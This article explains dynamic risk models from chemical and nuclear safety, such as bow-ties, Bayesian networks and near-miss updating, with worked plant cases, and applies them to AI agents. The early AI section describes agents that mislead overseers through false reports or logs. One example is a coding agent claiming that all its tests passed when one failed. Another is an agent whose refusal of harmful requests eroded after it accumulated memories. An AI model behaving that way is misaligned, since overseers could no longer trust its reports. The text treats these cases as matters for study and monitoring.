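# Dynamic risk models from chemical and nuclear safety, applied to autonomous AI agents

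## Basic ideas: accident scenarios, barriers and AI agents

Dynamic risk models estimate how close a hazardous system is to an accident and revise the estimate as evidence comes in. Chemical and nuclear engineers developed them from older methods that give a plant a single, fixed risk estimate. The evidence is ordinary plant data, such as alarms, test results for safety equipment, and reports of near misses. Researchers have begun to build similar models for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as files, code and networks. An agent can leak data much as a tank can leak gas, and operators want warning in both cases. Unlike a tank, however, an agent can be retrained overnight and can write its own activity logs.

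### Risk as a list of scenarios

The nuclear industry's working definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario s gets a row in a table, with its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole table:

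R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A hazard is a source of danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* carries a small one because the ship is a safeguard. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never eliminates it.

Many handbooks shorten this to "risk is probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick find misleading. For example, one risk might have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of killing one person, and another a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000 of killing a thousand people. Both multiply out to 0.001 expected deaths a year, but they call for quite different preparations, and they appear separately in the table.

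Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" to mean a degree of belief. Someone who gives something a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. They reserve "frequency" for counts from repeated trials. This distinction lets an analyst assign a probability to an accident that has never happened, as is usually the case for severe accidents and for accidents involving AI agents.

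Engineers call the full exercise a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its study of the Fukushima accident, marks the same set of triplets with a subscript c, for "complete", because the set is supposed to include all the important scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick added a row labelled "other" for scenarios missing from the list.

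### An overheating tank

Tank 610 at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, held methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C. In December 1984 about 500 kg of water got into the tank and reacted with the liquid, giving off heat. The vapour that escaped killed thousands of people. Sibilski (2020), in *Safety Layers and Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, used the tank to teach chemical engineers how to estimate such a risk, with numbers simple enough to follow by hand.

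The hazard is the methyl isocyanate. The top event is the moment when control is lost, here a runaway reaction that forces vapour out of the tank. A barrier is any device, procedure or person meant to prevent the top event or limit the harm that follows. Purdue University's *P2SAC Glossary Handout*, which covers process-safety terms, adds that a barrier must be effective, independent and auditable.

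Each barrier has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when someone needs it. The measure specifies "on demand" because safety equipment mostly sits idle, so it can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed. A former ExxonMobil engineer, writing in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction risk from AI, calls this the problem of hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre on the road at once, but a flat spare can go unnoticed for years, as can an emergency valve that is stuck open.

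A fault tree works backwards from the top event to its causes, through two kinds of gate. At an AND gate every cause must occur, and if the causes are independent their probabilities multiply. At an OR gate any single cause is enough, so for two independent causes the result is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For tank 610 the top event sits above an AND gate with four inputs:

- water enters the tank (Sibilski's calculation uses 0.1 times a year);
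- the design margin, meaning spare capacity, level alarms and operator training, does not contain the problem (PFD 0.1);
- the refrigeration that should hold the tank below 15°C does not work (PFD 0.1);
- nobody responds to the alarm by moving the contents to the empty spare tank (PFD 0.1).

The alarm response has its own OR gate, because it fails if the alarm does not sound or if the operators hear it and do not act. If those chances are 0.02 and 0.08, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.098, close to the 0.1 that Sibilski allows for a human response under the best of circumstances. Using 0.1 for the alarm response and multiplying the four inputs gives a top event frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year, or once in ten thousand years.

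An event tree starts from the top event and runs forwards, splitting in two at each remaining barrier according to whether it works or fails. Tank 610 had two. A relief line should have carried the vapour to a flare and burned it (PFD 0.1), and if that failed, the plant's emergency crew should have contained the release (PFD 0.1). So the tree has three endings:

- the flare burns the vapour: 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 times a year;
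- the flare fails and the crew contains the release: 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.000009 times a year;
- both fail and the gas reaches the city: 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001 times a year.

That last figure is one major release in a million years, the same as Sibilski's. It comes from a single formula: the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the PFD of every barrier in the way. (Sibilski first derives 0.21 initiating events a year, from one event in 4.8 years of operation, and then multiplies with 0.1. With 0.21 the answer is one release in about 480,000 years, which is hardly less comforting.)

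A bow-tie diagram, named for its shape, joins the fault tree and the event tree at the top event and marks the barriers on both sides. A nuclear PRA applies the same logic on a much larger scale. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a 2016 background paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that analysts take each initiating event, find every combination of failures that leads from it to a bad outcome such as core damage, and add up the frequencies of all the combinations that end in the same outcome.

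### One alarm and Bayes' rule

The tree gives an estimate before anything has happened. Bayes' rule revises an estimate once something has. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, counting both true and false alarms.

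Suppose a tank overheats in one shift out of 1,000. Its temperature alarm sounds in 95% of the shifts when the tank is overheating, and also, falsely, in 2% of the shifts when it is not. The alarm sounds. The probability that the tank is really overheating is

0.95 × 0.001 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.045

One alarm therefore raises the estimated probability of overheating from 0.1% to about 4.5%. Despite this 45-fold rise, the alarm is probably false, because overheating is so rare. A shift without an alarm lowers the probability to about 1 in 20,000. Both results depend on the 95% and 2% figures, and the arithmetic would not reveal an error in either.

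### Why a fixed assessment ages

The figure of one release in a million years applies to tank 610 as designed. Sibilski then compares the design with the tank's condition on the night of the accident.

| Barrier | PFD on paper | Condition in December 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Design margin and procedures | 0.1 | Operators had filled the tank to 85%, against a limit of 50% |
| Refrigeration | 0.1 | Managers had switched it off to save money |
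| Alarm and transfer to spare tank | 0.1 | Operators knew that pressure and temperature were rising; no record shows a transfer |
| Relief line and flare | 0.1 | The flare was out of service, awaiting four feet of new pipe |
| Emergency crew | 0.1 | Hose water reached 100 feet; the gas was escaping at 120 |

With every PFD at 1, a major release is as frequent as water getting in, which happens once in ten years. That is a hundred thousand times the paper figure. Nobody at the plant had the paper figure, since this style of analysis only took shape in the late 1980s and 1990s. But the figure in an assessment from 1980 would still have been one in a million per year on the night of the release, even though anyone could see that the pipe was missing and the refrigerator was not running.

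Barriers can be bypassed, but they can also wear out gradually. The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), uses the term "degraded failure" for a gradual or partial loss of function that may become catastrophic if left alone. Even for equipment that fails outright, at a constant rate, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on how often people check it. For example, a valve that develops a hidden fault once in five years on average is out of action about 9% of the time if technicians test it every year and repair what they find. If they test it only every three years, the share rises to about 25%.

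Near misses also make a fixed assessment out of date. If the refrigeration fails during a shift and the operators save the tank by hand, there is no damage, but the failure is evidence about how reliable the refrigeration is. A PFD of 0.1 chosen at the design stage does not include that evidence.

According to the National Research Council, most US nuclear plants update their risk assessments about every three years, and Japanese operators renewed theirs every five. In the assessments for the Fukushima plants, the estimated frequency of core damage at full power was about one in a million per reactor-year. Analysts had treated each reactor separately and assumed that a reactor that lost power could draw power from a neighbour, but Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi could not do this after the 2011 tsunami. Dynamic models are meant to keep risk estimates current between updates, either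 by recasting the bow-tie as a Bayesian network that is updated with data from near misses or by tracking the state of the plant from one reading to the next.

### AI agents, adaptive and deceptive

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its environment, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, "with little to no human oversight". Unlike earlier generative models, agents act directly on the systems they connect to, so the vocabulary of plant safety fits them fairly well. If a company gives a coding agent access to its customer database, the access is a hazard, an unauthorised copy leaving the network is a top event, and permission limits, automated monitors and human approvals are barriers.

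Good numbers are harder to get for AI agents. The engineer writing for MIRI points out that risk assessors in industry usually have years or decades of historical data and detailed causal models to work from, while the leading AI companies have benchmarks.

Most definitions of an agent mention adapting, meaning that the agent adjusts to circumstances within a task. A risk modeller needs a broader meaning, in which an *adaptive agent* is one whose behaviour changes through retraining, new versions, memory or response to its surroundings. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists what can change in an agent that keeps learning after release: the model's weights (its trained parameters), stored memories, tool definitions, skill libraries and workflow rules. A change to any of these can alter how the agent handles a request that it previously handled safely.

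Outsiders can measure the change by giving the agent the same tasks at two dates. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports such a test on a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model. After the agent had accumulated memories of earlier work, its rate of refusing harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The tasks have to stay the same. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) warns against simply plotting an agent's violations over time, because the incoming work also changes. For example, an email assistant may do worse in its third month only because the emails have become harder.

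A *deceptive agent* is one whose actions, statements or records mislead the people or systems overseeing it. The term implies nothing about inner experience. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also defines deception by its effects, but more narrowly. It counts a signal as deceptive if the signal leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver then acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This excludes hallucination, in which a model produces false or senseless content and gains nothing by it. For estimating risk, the wider definition is the safer starting point, since a false log entry distorts the estimate regardless of who benefits. The narrower one matters for repairs, because errors that benefit the agent do not average out over many reports as random errors tend to.

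*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of belief, which can be applied when the sender is a program. Under this definition, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it observes the statement to be true, and would act differently if it observed it to be false. An experimenter can check this by changing the facts and observing what the agent does. Suppose a coding agent reports that all its software tests passed, and the experimenter then makes one fail. If the agent starts working on the failing code but still reports that all tests passed, its actions reflect the failure even though its report doesn't.

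### Four assumptions

The calculations for tank 610 rest on four assumptions, and dynamic models for chemical and nuclear plants inherit them in one form or another:

1. **Known failure modes.** The list of scenarios includes every kind of failure that carries a substantial share of the risk.
2. **Stable causal structure.** The causes, effects and probabilities in the model go on describing the system for as long as people use the model.
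3. **Independent barriers, unchosen timing.** The failure of one barrier does not make the failure of another more likely, and nobody picks the moment at which the barriers have to work.
4. **Honest evidence.** Sensors, logs and reports may be noisy, but nothing in the monitored system shapes them to mislead the overseers.

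## Turning a bow-tie into a Bayesian network and updating it with near misses

The calculation for tank 610 was a small bow-tie, with the fault tree on the left and the event tree on the right. Engineers like the format because it fits causes and consequences on one page that people who do not work with probabilities can follow.

The bow-tie has two weaknesses as a way to estimate current risk. Its probabilities are fixed at the design stage, as the figures for tank 610 were. It also copes badly when the state of one component changes the probability that another will fail, because its gates multiply probabilities as though components failed independently.

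Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2013), in *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network*, proposed remedying both problems by converting the bow-tie into a Bayesian network and then updating the network with evidence from the plant. Khakzad's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Khakzad Rostami, 2012), explains the method in detail with worked numerical examples.

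### The conversion, step by step

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with a probability table for each variable. An arrow runs from a parent to a child and means that the parent's state directly affects the child's. The child's table lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents, called a root node, needs only one set of probabilities. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of the plant:

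P(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁ | parents of A₁) × P(A₂ | parents of A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | parents of Aₙ)

The recipe joins two older ones, for fault trees and for event trees:

1. Each basic failure at the bottom of the fault tree becomes a root node and keeps its probability from the bow-tie as a prior.
2. Each gate becomes a node whose table contains only ones and zeros. With two inputs there are four rows. An OR gate has a failure probability of 1 in the three rows where at least one input has failed. An AND gate has a 1 only in the row where both have.
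3. The top event is the last of the gate nodes, and it joins the two halves of the network.
4. Each barrier on the right becomes a safety node with two states, "works" and "fails".
5. A single consequence node collects the endings. It has one state for each ending of the event tree, plus an extra state called "safe".

The consequence node has a "safe" state because the network also covers days without an accident. An event tree starts from an accident already under way, so it has no branch for those days. In Khakzad Rostami's example, a petrol leak results in a pool fire if the petrol ignites and a vapour cloud if it doesn't, and these are the only outcomes in the bow-tie. In the network, when nothing leaks, the consequence node is in the "safe" state whether or not there is a flame nearby.

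With tables of ones and zeros, the network gives the same answers as the bow-tie, but an analyst can change the tables. Suppose engineers are unsure whether a control signal fails when either of two parts fails (an OR gate) or only when both do (an AND gate), but think OR is three times as likely. They can add a node that gives OR a probability of 0.75 and AND 0.25. In Khakzad Rostami's version of this example, observing a failure of the whole system then raises the probability of OR to about 0.79. Updating can therefore revise beliefs about the model's structure as well as about the parts, but only among structures that someone specified beforehand.

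### When two barriers need an arrow

The rule for drawing arrows between barriers is a comparison of two conditional probabilities. Barrier B needs an arrow from an earlier barrier A only if

P(B fails | A fails) ≠ P(B fails | A works)

The same test applies to the top event. If a barrier is more or less likely to fail once the top event has occurred, an arrow runs from the top event to that barrier. In the petrol example, a pilot light burns whether or not there is a leak, so ignition needs no arrow from the leak. But if escaping petrol generates static electricity, the leak makes a spark more likely, and the arrow is needed.

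Another of Khakzad Rostami's examples, a control system that feeds propane to a scrubbing column, illustrates how much one arrow can matter. If the automatic valve fails, an operator should close a manual one. In the first version of the model, the operator fails with probability 0.27 regardless of anything else. The system also fails with probability 0.27, and after a system failure the operator is at fault with probability 0.73.

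Khakzad Rostami then adds an alarm for the automatic valve, with an arrow from the alarm to the operator. The operator never acts when the alarm is silent, and fails to act only 1% of the time when it sounds for a real fault. The tables keep the operator's overall probability of failure at 0.27, yet the system's probability of failure drops to 0.12, and the probability that the operator was at fault drops to 0.13. The operator is idle just as often as before, but now almost always when the automatic valve is working and no action is needed.

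### The vapour cloud at Universal Form Clamp

The main worked case is a fire on 14 June 2006 at the Universal Form Clamp plant in Bellwood, Illinois. Steam coils overheated a mixture of heptane and mineral spirits in an open-top tank, and vapour spilled over the rim and ignited. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, the fire killed one contractor and injured two employees. CSB's *Mixing and Heating a Flammable Liquid in an Open Top Tank* (2007) attributes the accident to a process without adequate safety controls.

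In Khakzad Rostami's model, vapour overflows only if three systems fail: the automatic temperature control, the operator's manual check, and the ventilation hood over the tank. Each system has its own OR gate.

| System | Basic failures and their probabilities | Probability that the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control | Sensor 0.04; pneumatic unit 0.2015; automatic steam valve 0.0276 | 0.255 |
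| Manual control | Operator 0.02; infrared thermometer 0.0468; manual steam valve 0.0243 | 0.089 |
| Ventilation | Inadequate capacity 0.015; fan 0.01; fan belt 0.05; plugged duct 0.001 | 0.075 |

The systems meet at AND gates, so the probability of the top event is 0.255 × 0.089 × 0.075, or about 0.0017. (Without rounding along the way it is 0.00168.)

The right-hand side of the bow-tie has an ignition barrier, a sprinkler and an alarm. Khakzad Rostami's results imply that an escaping cloud ignites about one time in five. The sprinkler fails in 4% of fires and stays off if there is no fire. The alarm fails with probability 0.0013 if the vapour burns, but with probability 0.225 if it doesn't and the alarm has to react to the concentration of vapour in the air.

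The worst ending, a fire in which both the sprinkler and the alarm fail, therefore has a probability of

0.00168 × 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.0013 = 0.0000000175

or about one in 57 million. An unlit cloud that spreads without any alarm is far more likely, at 0.00168 × 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.0003. An analyst who gave the alarm a single failure probability would get one of these badly wrong. Using 0.0013 throughout would make the silent cloud look 170 times rarer than it is, and using 0.225 throughout would make the worst fire look 170 times more likely.

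An event tree can represent a barrier that depends on earlier barriers along the same branch, because an analyst can assign different probabilities to different branches. Khakzad Rostami used 0.0013 on one branch and 0.225 on another, and the bow-tie and the network produced the same probabilities. The abstract of the 2013 article therefore overstates the problem when it calls the bow-tie unable to represent conditional dependency. The bow-tie has trouble when one fault affects both sides of the diagram, as when a single power cut stops a pump on the left and silences an alarm on the right. A Bayesian network can represent that fault with one extra root node and two arrows.

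Neither form protects against a wrong input. Khakzad Rostami took the component probabilities from a 2002 handbook of offshore equipment and gave "inadequate capacity" of the ventilation a probability of 0.015. But according to Khakzad Rostami's own summary of the CSB's findings, the hood at Bellwood could not have collected that much vapour even with the fan running. The probability for this tank should have been 1, which raises the probability of an overflow from 0.00168 to 0.0225, about thirteen times as high. The company had also not designed the process to fire safety codes (CSB, 2007), so average figures for equipment were likely to understate the plant's risk.

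### Diagnosing a single accident

An analyst can enter evidence at any node of the network and recalculate the rest. Kanes, Ramirez-Marengo and colleagues distinguish forward from backward inference in *Developing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Assessment Using Bayesian Networks*, a joint project of ExxonMobil and Texas A&M University. Forward inference runs from causes to consequences, and is the only kind a bow-tie supports. Backward inference works from an observation to its probable causes.

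Suppose there has been a fire at the tank, and both the sprinkler and the alarm worked. What had failed beforehand? Since vapour overflowed, the automatic control must have failed, and a broken pneumatic unit is enough to make it fail. Bayes' rule then reduces to a division:

P(pneumatic unit failed | fire) = 0.2015 / 0.255 = 0.79

The same reasoning gives 0.67 for the fan belt and 0.53 for the infrared thermometer, but only 0.013 for a plugged duct, so maintenance staff would know where to look first.

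Khakzad Rostami also computes the most probable explanation, which is the most likely combination of states for all the components. In this combination, the pneumatic unit, the thermometer and the belt have failed, and every other cause in the fault tree is absent. Its probability is 0.244, so there is about a three-in-four chance that some other combination caused the accident. Investigators of the real accident found a broken fan belt and a malfunction in the temperature control. This match is mildly encouraging, but it does little to validate the model, because it is only one accident and Khakzad Rostami built the model from the report on it.

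Diagnosis does not change the probability tables. When the analyst clears the evidence of the fire, the pneumatic unit's failure probability returns to 0.2015, so the fire does not change the estimate for pneumatic units in general.

### Learning from counts of events

Experience accumulates only if the tables themselves change, a process Khakzad Rostami calls probability adapting. The evidence is the number of times each ending has occurred over some period, such as a year. In effect, each table becomes a running tally. The prior counts as a certain number of imagined past cases, and each real case adds to the total.

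Khakzad Rostami demonstrates this with four years of hypothetical data for the Bellwood tank. In the first two years, four vapour clouds disperse without igniting while the alarm works, and there is one fire in which both the sprinkler and the alarm work. In the fourth year, there is another unignited cloud and a fire in which the alarm fails. The worst outcome, a fire in which both the sprinkler and the alarm fail, never happens, but its estimated probability rises by four orders of magnitude, from one in 57 million to about one in 6,000.

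The principle is sound, and it is the main reason to collect data on near misses. The worst accident depends on the same safety barriers as milder ones, so milder events help estimate the risk of a disaster that nobody has seen. A cloud that drifts away harmlessly is evidence about the steam valves and the ventilation, and a small fire that fails to set off the alarm is evidence about the alarm.

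The size of the increase, however, depends heavily on how the data were constructed. Every case that Khakzad Rostami describes begins with an overflow, and the data leave out the uneventful batches. Updating the network with seven cases, all of them overflows, therefore produces an estimate that the tank overflows most of the time. Suppose that 0.00168 is the chance of an overflow per batch, and that the tank ran 1,000 batches in the four years. Seven overflows would then be a rate of 0.7%, about four times the prior, and that alone would make the worst outcome about four times as likely.

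Overflows can't explain the whole jump either. Raising their probability to 1 would multiply the probability of the worst ending by about 600, well short of 10,000. The rest must come from the barriers, most plausibly from the invented fire with the silent alarm, which had a prior probability of one in 770 per fire. Khakzad Rostami concludes that unless the safety measures improve, the worst ending "can be expected in the near future", but a probability of one in 6,000 would not support that even if the data were real.

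Anyone who adapts a network from a near-miss log must therefore also record normal operation, or at least know how much of it there was.

### Updating a failure rate: the sugar refinery

A simpler method keeps the bow-tie and updates the numbers in it directly. Khakzad Rostami applies it to the Imperial Sugar plant in Georgia, where a dust explosion in February 2008 set off a second, much more destructive one. The bow-tie has three barriers: an alarm for high dust concentration, measures to stop the dust igniting, and vents to stop a first explosion from causing a second.

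Suppose that a barrier fails at some unknown rate λ per year. The analyst expresses uncertainty about λ as a gamma distribution, which has a shape α and a second parameter β:

f(λ) ∝ λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ), with mean α/β

If failures come at random at a steady rate, the number r that occur in t years follows a Poisson distribution:

P(r | λ) = (λt)^r × e^(−λt) / r!

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two, λ^(α+r−1) × e^(−(β+t)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with α + r in place of α and β + t in place of β. The new mean rate is

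(α + r) / (β + t)

The prior is equivalent to having watched the barrier for β years and counted α failures. The update adds the new failures to α and the new years of observation to β, then divides the first total by the second to estimate the failure rate.

For the dust alarm, α is 0.88 and the prior mean is 0.349 failures a year, which makes β about 2.53 years. In four years of made-up operation the alarm fails seven times. The new mean is (0.88 + 7) / (2.53 + 4) = 1.207 failures a year, more than three times the old one. The probability of at least one failure within a year, 1 − e^(−λ), goes from 29% to 70%. (The thesis prints the count as "4 + 3 + 1 = 7". If the three numbers are right and the sum is wrong, the rate comes out at 1.36.)

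The alarm's estimate moves so far because its prior is weak. The vents' prior has a shape of 8.98 and a mean of 0.192 failures a year, which is equivalent to about 47 years of observation. If the vents had failed seven times in four years, or 1.75 times a year, their estimate would have risen only to 0.31. An analyst who is too confident when setting the prior can leave the model barely responsive to new failures, and the formula includes no warning of this.

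The gamma-Poisson method also counts failures per year without counting how often the barrier had to act. It counts every incident in which the dust ignited as a failure of the alarm, but ignores the near misses in which the alarm worked. A dustier year puts more demands on the alarm, so its failure rate seems to rise even if the alarm is as reliable as before. When the number of demands is known, a beta distribution is the better choice. With parameters a and b, its mean failure probability is a / (a + b). Each failure adds one to a, and each success adds one to b.

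The model can also be updated before anything fails. On the left side of the same bow-tie, Khakzad Rostami links the probabilities of two causes to measurements of the plant. The estimated probability that a dust pipe clogs within a year is 0.178 when air moves through it at 2 metres per second and 0.102 at 4 metres per second, so the estimate falls as soon as an operator speeds up the fan. The formula behind these estimates is poorly supported, because Khakzad Rostami fits its four parameters to four failure times, leaving no data to check the fit. Kanes and colleagues instead model ageing by giving each component a distribution of times to failure. An OR gate then fails when the first of its inputs fails, and an AND gate when the last one does.

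### Near misses at nuclear plants

Invented counts can show how a method works, but testing it requires real ones, which the nuclear industry has. An accident precursor is a near miss or partial failure in which part of an accident path occurred. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* looks for precursors in the event reports that US nuclear plants must file.

NRC analysts do not simply count these events. They put each one into a risk model of the plant where it happened and calculate how close it came to core damage. If something has set an accident in motion, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage given whatever equipment had failed. If equipment was out of order but nothing called on it, they calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage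 while it lasted. That is roughly

(core damage frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × duration

Suppose a failed emergency diesel generator raises the frequency of core damage from 1 to 3 in 100,000 per year, and the fault lasts 96 days. The added probability of core damage is 0.00002 × 96/365, or about 5 in a million. This exceeds one in a million, the threshold for a faulty condition to count as a precursor. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

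How long a fault lasts can matter as much as what failed. At Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, in May 2024, an operator closed a valve on one train of the residual heat removal system while the other train was out for maintenance. The plant lost a safety function entirely, but the operator reopened the valve four minutes later and the NRC rated the event as having very low significance. At Catawba 2, only a damper controller failed, on the ventilation fan for a diesel generator's room, but the fault lasted 274 days and counted as a precursor.

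Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts dismissed 141 at the first screening and studied the other 24, nine of which proved to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding with no event report. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began.

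Two of those 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would not show this, since 72 precursors in ten years looks almost the same as 74. The decade's total risk therefore depends heavily on whether one or two severe events happened to fall within it. Trends are also hard to establish from so few events. Precursors involving diesel generators reached 16 in the last three years, equal to the highest number for any three-year period, but their ten-year trend is still not statistically significant.

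A precursor's score comes from the plant model, so it can be no better than the model's list of accident paths. This limit is a fairly minor concern for the nuclear industry, since Hunter reports no new component failure modes or mechanisms in the decade's precursors.

### Would near misses have predicted Texas City?

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled it because of a faulty level reading. The relief valves opened, and the overflow filled a blowdown drum that had no flare to burn off the excess. Flammable liquid shot out of the drum and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In *Modelling of BP Texas City refinery accident using dynamic risk assessment approach*, Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt (2010) reviewed the unit's history to see whether a model updated with near misses would have given a warning.

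Kalantarnia's thesis gives the details, beginning with a trial of the method on the NRC's precursor data for 1993, when pressurised water reactors lost outside power twice. The model includes the probability that a particular relief valve is not needed during such an event. This probability has a beta prior with a = 10.56 and b = 0.44, which gives a mean of 0.96. The valve was not needed in one of the two events, so the updated mean should be (10.56 + 1) / (11 + 2) = 0.889, the figure in the published analysis used as a benchmark. The thesis gives 0.826 because it adds both events to b instead of only one. The error is small and easy to make, and the result looks plausible.

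For Texas City, Kalantarnia drew an event tree that starts with too much liquid entering the tower and runs through 17 barriers to 190 possible outcomes. Each outcome is a process upset, a shutdown or a release, costed at $10,000, $100,000 or $10 million. Kalantarnia set the barriers' prior probabilities from plant data and expert judgement, then updated them with the events recorded in each year from 1994 onwards. The CSB's investigators listed eight events from 1994 to 2004 in the most serious category: six vapour releases and two fires. In one, somebody left a vent valve open for more than 20 hours during a start-up.

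The model's expected annual loss from releases rises 37-fold over the eleven years, from $2,590 to $96,600. Kalantarnia concludes that the accident was predictable and that the method might have prevented it.

These numbers fit the unit's own record poorly. At $10 million per release, a loss of $96,600 a year implies a release probability of just under 1% a year. But the unit had already had eight releases and fires in about eleven years, or roughly 0.7 a year. Even after the model was updated with those events, its estimate was about 75 times lower than the recorded rate. Strong priors are probably part of the reason. Each relief valve on the tower starts with a = 80 and b = 5,253, which is equivalent to having observed 80 failures in 5,333 demands. Eight more failures in a row would raise its estimated failure probability only from 1.50% to 1.65%.

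The curve does not single out 2005 either. It rises most steeply, in proportional terms, in the first year, when three releases in February 1994 help push the estimate up fivefold. In the last year it rises by 17%. A manager who took the model seriously would have acted in 1995, which would have been a good time, but could have made the same decision by reading the list of releases.

Kalantarnia also had the benefit of hindsight and took the accident scenario from reports on the explosion, so the assumption that the failure modes are known was guaranteed to hold. Records of minor upsets were not available, and Kalantarnia expects that they would have made the curve steeper. The larger gap is that the study includes no refinery units with similar histories that never exploded. The value of a warning depends on how often it sounds when nothing is wrong, as with the temperature alarm on the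 overheating tank, and a study of one unit that exploded cannot measure that.

A yearly update is too slow for an accident that develops within a single start-up. *Make Bow-tie Dynamic by Rethinking it as a Hierarchical Bayesian Network* (Vairo, Benvenuto and colleagues, 2022) describes a much faster method, applied to the transfer of liquefied natural gas between shore and ship. Neural networks predict critical readings such as temperature and pressure about half an hour ahead, another model infers the hidden condition of the equipment from these predictions, and the bow-tie's probabilities change while the transfer is still going on. In the published example, all the components are in a safe state, with probabilities of working above 0.999, so it does not show how the network would respond to a leak.

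## Tracking an accident as it unfolds

Near-miss records improve estimates of how often equipment fails, but an operator responding to an alarm needs to know what condition the plant is in now and what condition it will be in ten minutes from now. Instruments provide only part of this information, since a sensor can miss a real problem or give a false alarm. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) combines the readings as they come in and keeps a running estimate of the plant's condition.

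### Predict, then correct

A DBN is a Bayesian network repeated over time steps, usually with arrows from one step to the next. In its simplest form it has a hidden state, which nobody can observe directly, and two probability tables. The transition table gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The sensor table gives the chance of each reading in each state.

Suppose the tank can be normal, degraded (the cooling is weak and the temperature is slowly rising) or in a runaway reaction. The probabilities below are per minute.

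| State now | Normal next | Degraded next | Runaway next | Alarm sounds in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Degraded | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Runaway | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

Runaway is an absorbing state: once the tank has entered it, it cannot leave.

Every minute the program goes through the same cycle, known as filtering. It predicts the new state from the old estimate and the transition table, then corrects the prediction with the latest reading, using Bayes' rule. In one formula,

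bₜ(x) = c × P(eₜ | x) × Σ P(x | x′) × bₜ₋₁(x′)

bₜ(x) is the probability that the tank is in state x at minute t, given every reading so far, and eₜ is the latest reading. The sum is the prediction, taken over all the states x′ that the tank might have been in a minute earlier. P(eₜ | x) comes from the sensor table, and c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The tank is certainly normal at the start, so the prediction for the first minute is 0.98 normal and 0.02 degraded. When the alarm sounds, the correction gives 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 for normal and 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0060 for degraded. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0158, gives a 62% probability that the tank is normal and a 38% probability that it is degraded.

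The second prediction starts from those figures:

- normal: 0.62 × 0.98 + 0.38 × 0.10 = 0.646
- degraded: 0.62 × 0.02 + 0.38 × 0.85 = 0.335
- runaway: 0.38 × 0.05 = 0.019

The alarm sounds again. Multiplying the current probabilities of the three states by 0.01, 0.30 and 0.90 gives 0.0065, 0.1005 and 0.0171. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become about 5% normal, 81% degraded and 14% runaway.

If the third minute is silent, the estimate becomes 21% normal, 76% degraded and 3% runaway. A real runaway cannot reverse, but the probability of one can drop from 14% to 3% even if nothing in the tank has improved, because the silence is evidence that the reaction had not run away in the first place.

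The order of the readings matters too, which a simple count of alarms would miss. The tank is 73% likely to be normal after an alarm followed by a silent minute, but 49% likely if the silent minute came first.

The program can use the same tables to make a forecast by repeating the prediction step without new readings. Ten minutes after the second alarm, the probability of a runaway would be 36%, up from 14%. An operator deciding whether to move the contents to a spare tank would want both numbers.

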